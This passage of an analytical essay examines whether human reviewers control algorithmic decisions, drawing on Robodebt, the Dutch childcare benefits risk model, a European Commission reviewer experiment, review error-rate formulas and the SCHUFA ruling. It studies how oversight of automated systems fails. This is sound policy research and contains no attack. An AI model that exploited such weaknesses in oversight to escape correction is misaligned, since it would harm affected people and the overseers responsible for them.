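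Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system used machine learning. The main account of it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits agency trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims, producing a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Every month the model gave new claims and changes to existing ones a total score between 0 and 1. In principle officials checked every claim above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring claims below that.

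One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The agency's director told the authority that not having Dutch nationality raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score by itself. The authority could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said its use had begun in 2013. The agency removed the indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

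Nationality was a poor proxy for entitlement to the benefit. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence, for which the model had no indicator. A Polish nurse living lawfully in Utrecht could therefore get a higher risk score than a Dutch neighbour with the same job, income and childcare. This is a failure of tracking, because the score responded to her nationality, which did not affect her entitlement. Removing the nationality indicator did not solve the problem. A 2022 government analysis found that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. Amsterdam later faced a similar difficulty when it tried to build a fair welfare fraud model.

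The data protection authority found three violations. The agency had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them, used nationality in the model although a less intrusive method was possible, and used it in searches for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory. It imposed a fine in December 2021.

### From a high score to a stopped benefit

The model's score sent a claim to an official but did not decide anyone's entitlement. The agency withheld payment on a new claim until the official had finished, but kept paying the old amount on an existing claim. The official usually asked the parent for documents. If the parent did not answer fully, the law required a reminder, and the agency could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed.

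Officials often did not follow these steps. The agency later examined a sample of its own files in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Among 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, officials asked for information in 448 cases and received no answer or an incomplete one in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221 cases. In some workflows they stopped the benefit too early, when they sent the reminder. They telephoned the parent or a third party, such as the childcare centre, in 96 of the 600 cases.

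The model selected about 26,000 childcare claims and 67,000 rent benefit claims in total, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. A parent could lose money because a document was missing, so this figure is not evidence that the model was right. The figure also can't be used as an error rate because the agency's study did not reassess the claims.

The agency attached the label "intent or gross negligence" to 3,085 of the selected childcare claims, and it could refuse a payment plan to parents with this label. During some periods, any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label, so the agency treated the size of a debt as if it were evidence of the parent's state of mind.

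Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities, were falsely accused of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Since the government began repairing the damage in 2020, a separate body has handled compensation for affected parents, including for harm from manual checks after the model selected them. By January 2024 it had recognised as victims about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected. In December 2024 the government had not yet decided whether people should receive anything for the use of the model itself.

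### Control in the two systems

Affected people had some formal control in both countries. Australians could correct the figures online or go to a tribunal, and Dutch parents could object and appeal, but few were in a good position to do so. An Australian who did not know how the department had calculated her debt could hardly show what was wrong with it. In the Netherlands, almost 93,000 claims were selected, and applicants lodged 3,700 objections. In the agency's sample of selected childcare claims, 46 of 67 objections and requests for revision succeeded. The agency chose the sample to include different outcomes, so this is not a general success rate, but the result makes it likely that some parents who never objected would have won.

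The four conditions for an effective reviewer show how little the staff could do.

| Condition | Robodebt staff | Dutch officials |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Most cases in the 2016 version were meant to reach no one; later staff worked under rules that still allowed averaging | They took every decision and could approve a claim |
| Epistemic access | They often had the tax figure but no details from the employer | They saw the parent's documents, but not the indicators behind the score |
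| Self-control | The department relied on short-term and agency workers, and some staff felt ill-prepared | Instructions left them some discretion, but some workflows stopped benefits too early |
| Fitting intentions | Some objected to the scheme, while managers pursued savings | The agency gave priority to fraud and applied the rules strictly until the end of 2019 |

The missing reasons for the risk scores may have mattered less in individual Dutch decisions than they first appear to. Officials could check a claim against the law using the parent's contract, bills and income, without knowing what had produced the score. Not knowing could even protect a parent if the official would otherwise have treated "not Dutch" as a warning. But the official did know that the system had scored the claim as high-risk, and could not tell whether this was because of an unusual number of childcare hours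 or the parent's nationality. An official who saw the indicators across many files could have noticed that nationality was one of them and reported it. The lack of reasons therefore did the most harm by making it harder for the institution to learn from its own staff.

The institutions had the most control. Human Services could have stopped averaging at any time, and the Dutch agency did switch off its model. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, Robodebt comes close to being under meaningful human control. It responded to its managers' main reason, which was to save money, at least until the savings failed to appear. Several senior officials knew how averaging worked and that there were doubts about its legality, so the scheme can also be traced to people who should answer for it. It was out of control only from the recipients' point of view and by legal standards.

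### Would a human check have prevented the harm?

The Royal Commission seems to support the view that human involvement would have reduced the harm. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor. The practice before 2015 also supports this view, because officers who obtained pay details from an employer could see which fortnights a person had worked.

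But staff did handle cases in some versions of the scheme. The first full version, from July 2015, was manual because the online system was still under development. Staff also relied on the tax figure when a recipient did not respond, and the use of averaging rose sharply. In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before any calculation by averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the human services department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66% of debt calculations over the following three financial years. Even a careful officer who confirmed that a recipient had not replied and that the division was correct could approve a debt that had no legal basis.

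Before 2015, the duty to find evidence thus protected people more than the presence of an officer did. That duty also limited the number of cases. Human Services had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years, and checking them at the old rate of 20,000 files a year would have taken 43 years. Proper checks would have prevented much of the harm, partly by catching errors and partly by making the scheme too slow and expensive to run. The department removed the checks that made debts reliable because the expected savings depended on skipping them.

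The Dutch case is harder for people who trust human review as a safeguard, because an official reviewed every claim the model selected. The agency's study compared childcare claims selected by the model with claims that staff checked because the amounts were high. It found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly. Reminders were rare in both groups, and rarer in the comparison group. The agency's own employees examined the files and recorded only which steps officials had taken, so the result cannot show that the treatment was fair. It does suggest that the strict rules and habits would have harmed people however their claims were selected, although the model influenced whose claims were reviewed.

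Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) likewise describes the model as a small but important aspect of the scandal. Officials also discriminated without using the model. The data protection authority found that they had searched applicants' records by nationality after fraud signals, and in two investigations had requested the details of all applicants with a particular nationality.

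A well-informed official checking the cases might have saved individual parents, particularly if the official had telephoned them and waited for their papers, but could not have made the rules less strict. These two cases cannot isolate a reviewer's effect on decisions as an experiment can, but they make it doubtful that adding a reviewer is enough when the policy itself is unlawful or harsh.

### What outsiders warned, and what became of it

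Human Services did not consult welfare organisations before it launched Robodebt. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister about the inaccurate debts, the penalty and the difficulty of finding old pay records. The minister dealt with some practical complaints but kept income averaging and the reversed burden of proof. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, also raised concerns with her superiors in 2016. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, who did not engage with her concerns.

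The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn benefit decisions, gave the clearest warnings. Its members set aside a number of debts because averaging alone did not prove them, and a decision of 8 March 2017 concluded that the method was unlawful. The law required the government to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and it could appeal to a higher level if it disagreed. Human Services neither gave the decisions due regard nor appealed. It corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them.

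The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a better chance to examine the scheme as a whole. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then explained it away with a false account of how the plan had changed. Human Services staff contributed a good deal to his April 2017 report, which did not question the legality of averaging. This independent review made matters worse, because ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. When the Ombudsman prepared to raise the legality of averaging in a second report in 2019, Human Services persuaded him to leave it out.

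Dutch authorities met similar resistance. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the benefits agency's approach had been disproportionately harsh. That year the data protection authority received two tips about the use of nationality and questioned the tax authority, which replied in July that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The benefits agency's director conceded in April 2019 that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. The model used the nationality indicator until October 2018, so a truthful answer could have ended its use about 15 months earlier. The data protection authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

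Three of the six questions to ask about an expert committee matter most in this history: what it may see, whether anyone publishes its advice, and whether the institution has to reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made recommendations on all three. It recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on benefits, that heads of departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and that departments consult welfare organisations before changing the benefits system.

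The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. Terry Carney is a law professor and former tribunal member whose published criticism of averaging had helped to prompt the Clayton Utz advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural sources of harm. Robodebt supports his argument, because the department had expert advice on averaging and a strong financial reason to ignore it.

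## A European Commission experiment on human reviewers

To isolate what a human reviewer adds, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. One group chose between applicants with advice from an AI system that took gender and nationality into account, a second had advice from a system that ignored both, and a third had no AI advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

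### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted real applicants, because people may not care whom they choose when the applicants are invented. In February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public and gave them two tasks. In the first, which simulated a job, participants added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. In the second, which simulated a loan, they decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points and an investment turned these into 300. On average, they offered to repay 108 points.

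The team then trained models to predict who would do well, using age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory system also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For the fair system, the team first tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, but could not protect gender and nationality at the same time. It therefore removed both variables, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to about 85%.

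Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair. The screen listed the applicants' characteristics. Professionals with an AI system also saw a grade for each relevant characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Earnings in the hiring task depended on one of the people the participant had hired. The participant received four points for each sum that person got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Lenders received what one of their borrowers repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

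The researchers measured bias in two ways. Before the choices, they asked the professionals how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then estimated the effect of gender and nationality on the choices themselves. In simplified form, the equation was:

P(choose applicant 1) = a + b·W + c·I + effects of age, education, income and interview score

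W compares the two applicants' genders. It is 1 when only the first is a woman, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both have the same gender. The variable I works in the same way for Italians and Germans. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.05, a woman has a 55% chance of being hired over an otherwise identical man. Simply counting the women hired could have confused the effect of gender with that of, say, income.

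### How far the professionals followed the advice

The professionals followed both systems equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair system more. They did not follow either system much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Participants who had the fair system did not rate it as fairer, although the instructions described it that way. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An organisation therefore learns little about its human oversight by asking reviewers how they use a system.

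| | Hiring: correct sums per person | Lending: points repaid |
|---|---|---|
| People chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| People chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| The fair AI's own recommendations | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| People chosen with the discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| The discriminatory AI's own recommendations | 64.8 | 119.8 |

Professionals who decided alone did no better than random selection, and the system's advice did not improve their results. They would have earned slightly more by following it. In the hiring task, following the discriminatory system would have gained them about five extra sums, worth 84 cents.

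Weak advice still affected who got the job or loan. Without AI, the participants as a whole favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the advantage for women, but German participants who used it continued to favour Germans. The discriminatory system reduced Italians' chances. The 2025 report states that the discriminatory system also reduced the bias against men and made male participants biased against women, but Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports an overall bias against women.

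Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the AI, and that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least in this setting. The second is harder to establish, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with it. They may have chosen as they would have alone, influenced slightly by the grades.

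This result also weakens the worry that a fair system could help a prejudiced manager discriminate more precisely. A manager who slightly prefers men may misjudge applicants when he works alone and sometimes hire a woman by mistake. If an unbiased system tells him exactly how good each applicant is, he can hire the man whenever the woman is only a little better. The researchers tested for this effect and did not find it.

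### What the interviews added, and the limits of the design

The team interviewed 13 of the professionals, held workshops with seven of them, and then discussed the results with AI experts and Commission policymakers. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employers and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when they conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

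These answers relate to two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective reviewer. A professional who puts company policy before fairness may lack fitting intentions, and one who never learns the outcome of a decision lacks some of the knowledge the job requires. The answers also suggest that the experiment could understate how much people defer at work, because no participant had a manager who expected them to follow the system. But the interviewees were a few volunteers, nine of them Italian, so their views are more useful for suggesting explanations than for estimating what most professionals think.

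The design has other limits. Participants had the same information about an applicant as the AI, whereas a Dutch benefits official could telephone a parent or read a childcare contract. Much of the case for human review depends on such extra evidence. Participants also chose between two people, while most officials decide whether one person meets a legal standard. They made a dozen quick choices for a few euros, without training or feedback, and could not seriously harm anyone. The researchers also told them about the discrimination at the start, which real reviewers usually have to discover for themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and an override button are not enough, but it did not test well-equipped reviewers.

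### When a reviewer reduces errors

Reviewers can also add errors. Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The final error rate is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second the errors the reviewer creates. Review therefore reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

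In an example with invented figures, a system produces 1,000 outputs, and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors and overturns only 3% of the correct outputs. The reviewer therefore corrects 25 of the 50 errors but introduces an average of 28.5 new ones among the 950 correct outputs, which raises the error rate from 5% to 5.35%.

The reviewer's task becomes harder as the system improves:

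| System's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong output than a correct one | Highest tolerable f if the reviewer catches half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

Almost any review helps when a system is very poor. Auditors of Michigan's MIDAS found that 93% of its automated fraud findings were wrong. At that error rate, a reviewer who decided whether to overturn each finding by tossing a coin would reduce the share of wrong results to 50%. A reviewer of a good system has to find a few errors among many correct outputs, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* points out that an accurate system's errors are especially difficult to detect.

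The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all recommendations to suspend a housing allowance for fraud. The reviewer then saves an honest claimant's allowance by correcting an error, and lets a fraudulent claim continue by creating one. If a wrongful suspension is w times as bad as a wrongful payment, review reduces the total harm when w·e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. With the figures above, this happens when w exceeds 1.14. If w is 2, review reduces the harm from 100 units to 78.5, even though it increases the number of errors.

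Suppose instead that the system recommends refusing parole, and that releasing a dangerous prisoner is five times as bad as holding a harmless one. The same reviewer then raises the harm from 50 units to 167.5. No experiment can determine these weights. An agency or a legislature has to choose them, and should do so openly, because whether human review is worth having can depend on them.

An average can also hide discrimination. A reviewer who corrects errors about Germans but not errors about Italians may lower the total error rate while making the treatment of the two groups less equal. The city in the housing allowance example would need to measure d and f separately for claimants with regular and irregular wages.

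Reviewers also cannot catch errors in outputs that never reach them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Each set-up's labels matched those of human coders on about 70% of the questions. Yorke then applied the same rule to every set-up, flagging an output for human review if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. Yorke did not test reviewers, but if a system is wrong about 30% of the time and a person sees 0.9% of its outputs, even a perfect reviewer can catch only about 3% of the errors.

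### Officials who ignored, followed or corrected a system

In *"Just Like I Thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Experiments with public officials do not show that they simply obey machines. Relying on intuition is useful when the system is wrong and the officer is right, but a fair system will not correct a prejudiced officer who accepts only the advice he already agrees with.

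*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. None of them found that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily if it fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers' behaviour depends partly on recent news, and the results of a test may not hold a year later.

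In at least one real system, staff overrode some of the machine's wrong recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in the United States where staff used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants had no other evidence.

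*Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, reports a similar case. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and noticed that the summary described something completely different. According to the interviewee who told the story, the person concerned might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. Here too, the social worker could compare the output with a source she knew. One anecdote does not show how often social workers miss such errors.

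Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people in the United States to decide on parole for fictional candidates. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average gap in a participant's accuracy between black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with a recommendation and 11 when the chart was added. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

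Chance could also explain the whole improvement. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. A person with no bias who is right 60% of the time will show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers harmless, but a repeat with equal numbers would be more convincing. They also generated the recommendations and charts artificially, which let them control the bias but makes it uncertain how people would respond to a working system.

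Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested something similar in 2019 by asking people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a risk score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. So people followed weak advice in some experiments and ignored good advice in others. Independent evidence about the case, together with the authority to act on it, seems to help most.

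### Volume and time in the 2026 Iran war

Reviewers need time to compare an output with independent evidence, and they may not have enough when a system works faster. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

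A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so each could have spent longer than that on a target. If 50 teams shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have had 72 minutes per target. They may also have examined some targets before the war. The rate shows how many trained people real review would require, but not whether the military had them.

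The cause of the Minab strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

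Amodei's statement and the press reports could both be true. If a reviewer checks a target against the same outdated records that the system used, the reviewer will repeat the error, however long the check takes. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to obtain a newer image or follow up a warning. The case also shows a limit of control after the fact, since no later review can reverse a strike, whereas the Dutch government could compensate parents years later.

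Financial regulators have also begun to doubt human review of single outputs. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. On this view, a bank that uses generative AI should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that in June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, called it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything that AI agents do. Agents are systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves, such as making payments or trading.

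Some banks and insurers had already told the regulator that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. According to the Bank of England's (2026) summary of these discussions, several firms favour more testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. These firms have a commercial interest in needing fewer reviewers, but their point about speed is sound. Their approach would move control from people in the loop to people over it. That may be enough for a bank's losses, which the bank can measure and absorb, but it gives less protection to a customer whose account an agent has wrongly frozen, unless she can also reach someone who can unfreeze it.

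### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green drew a broader conclusion from such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress an official's freedom to depart from the output, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed systems. A government can answer criticism of a model by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and the agency and its supplier can both blame that person when something goes wrong.

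The Dutch benefits agency's risk model fits this description. An official examined every selected claim, yet the model used nationality for years. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes the same reliance on staff in Avola, a tool that supports decisions about benefits. According to a public register, Avola decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. But caseworkers may trust it too much because they think it "simply implements the law", and if they miss an error, someone entitled to a benefit can lose it.

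Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, similarly called for randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It argued that a system should not be used in its current form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The Act requires human oversight, so whether oversight works is a practical question for developers and deployers.

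The city in the housing allowance example could run such a test by mixing files with known correct answers into the caseworkers' normal work and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct flags they reject. A small test would reveal serious failures, such as caseworkers who confirm everything, but not whether review is useful when its benefits and harms are close. If the caseworkers overturn 6 of 200 correct flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. With an error rate of 5%, review could be either useful or harmful within that range. The city would need several thousand files to be reasonably sure.

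An agency that applies Green's standard to a new system should also test its existing practice for comparison. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals who worked without AI did no better than chance and had biases of their own. If an agency must prove that a new system and its reviewers work, but never has to examine its existing practice, it may keep a worse process. This does not weaken Green's main point that an agency with no evidence about its reviewers should not present them as a safeguard.

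### Replies to Green

Many researchers accept Green's evidence but think that better oversight is possible. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends clear rules on when to override a system, training, continuous monitoring of the final decisions, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The interviewees had asked for much of this. However, the experiment did not test any of these measures, so it provides stronger evidence of the problems with human oversight than of how well the measures would address them.

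Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, assumes that reviewers will fail. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes treating them the way democracies treat officeholders. Constitutions limit officeholders' power because anyone may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His six principles include justifying decisions, limiting the length of mandates and deciding collectively. He also distinguishes reviewers who must approve a decision, such as a caseworker who confirms a suspension, from those who correct it afterwards, such as an appeal officer.

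The error formula shows how much difference a collective decision could make. In this example, the earlier illustrative reviewer, who catches half of the errors and overturns 3% of correct outputs, is joined by an equally good colleague who judges independently.

| Rule for overturning an output | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 3% | 5.35% |
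| Either of two reviewers can overturn | 75% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Both reviewers must agree | 25% | 0.09% | 3.8% |

With the same people and the same system, the rule determines whether review makes the original 5% better or worse. Requiring both reviewers to agree gives the fewest errors but leaves more honest claimants without their allowance, so the city might prefer another rule if it thinks wrongful suspensions are much worse than wrongful payments. The results in the table also depend on the two reviewers making different mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading score, or the junior reviewer copies the senior one, the second reviewer adds little.

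Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people than on one person's relationship with a machine. Professionals develop their judgement by consulting and disagreeing with colleagues. An AI system that appears certain may discourage them from asking colleagues, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may make them less tolerant of criticism. Banks also wants professionals to work with developers, for example by helping to collect data and monitor models. Oversight, in Banks's view, also includes professionals' relationships with the people their decisions affect.

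Banks's view fits several of the failures described above. Dutch officials seldom telephoned parents or childcare centres, although one call could have replaced a missing document. The Commission's participants worked alone at a screen and could not ask applicants anything, so their results neither support nor refute her view. To test it, an agency could let some reviewers discuss difficult cases with colleagues and call the people concerned, then compare their corrections with those of reviewers who work alone. Such contact takes staff time, which agencies often adopt AI systems to save. If reviewers fail without such contact and the agency cannot spare the time for it, then by Green's standard the agency should not use the system for that decision.

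## The SCHUFA judgment and the UK rules on meaningful human involvement

Green would make agencies prove that their reviewers improve decisions. European data protection law requires less. Its main rule on automated decisions depends on whether a human took part at all, so courts and regulators have had to decide when a person's signature at the end of an automated process counts as taking part.

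### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a general prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

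There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, which according to the CJEU include the same three rights and measures against errors and discrimination. Stricter limits apply to special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion.

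A city that wanted its fraud model to suspend housing allowances by itself would realistically need a law that allows it. A cleaner who needs the allowance for her rent has no contract with the city that requires automation, and she cannot freely refuse consent.

The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If software alone stops the cleaner's allowance, she can demand that a human look at her case. But if a caseworker confirms the score in a few seconds and this counts as a human decision, Article 22 does not protect her, although she may still have an ordinary appeal. The GDPR's duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" clearly applies to solely automated decisions, but may not apply to others.

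### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts her behaviour from how that group behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

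The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the CJEU held that producing the score is already an automated decision about the applicant.

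The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Dividing the work between two companies could thus have avoided a duty that a single company would have had. The ruling places the duty on the company that has the information. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their production.

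The judges did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the conclusion depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about what banks do. A court with evidence that loan officers often depart from the score could reach the opposite result.

A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose the city's model flags 1,000 claims, 950 of them correctly. One caseworker reads the payslips, ignores the score and finds 45 of the 50 wrong flags, so she confirms 955 claims. Another confirms all 1,000 without reading them. Agreement is 95.5% in one case and 100% in the other, and both could pass for "almost all cases". The difference would become clear if the city showed them the same files with low scores. The careful caseworker would still suspend 955 claims, and her colleague none. A better measure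 of how much a decision draws on a score is therefore:

influence = P(suspension | file, high score) − P(suspension | file, low score)

The influence is 0 for the careful caseworker and 1 for the other. The CJEU did not require a test like this, but a city could run it on copies of old files.

### Welfare and police scores

In the housing allowance example, the city runs the model itself, so it cannot blame another organisation for the score. The city could still argue that SCHUFA applies only to cases with several parties, because the judges mentioned the three parties involved when they described the risk of circumvention. But it makes more sense to treat any score that settles the outcome as a decision, no matter who confirms it afterwards. Otherwise, the cleaner would have a claim if the city bought its scores but not if it produced them itself, which would be strange.

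The Dutch childcare benefit model is a harder case. Officials cut the benefit in far fewer than "almost all" of the claims the model selected, but they did not pay new claims while they checked them. The score largely determined that delay, which can seriously affect a parent who has to pay a nursery. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the delay itself could be an automated decision, even though a human made every later decision.

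The GDPR mostly does not cover scores used by police, but a separate EU directive on police data contains a similar prohibition, and a court could apply the reasoning in SCHUFA to it by analogy. A risk score plays the determining role if a force visits nearly everyone in the top hundred, but probably not if officers weigh the score against other intelligence and often decide against a visit. A map of burglary hotspots likely falls outside the rule because it ranks streets and does not evaluate a particular person.

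### Explanations and symbolic reviewers

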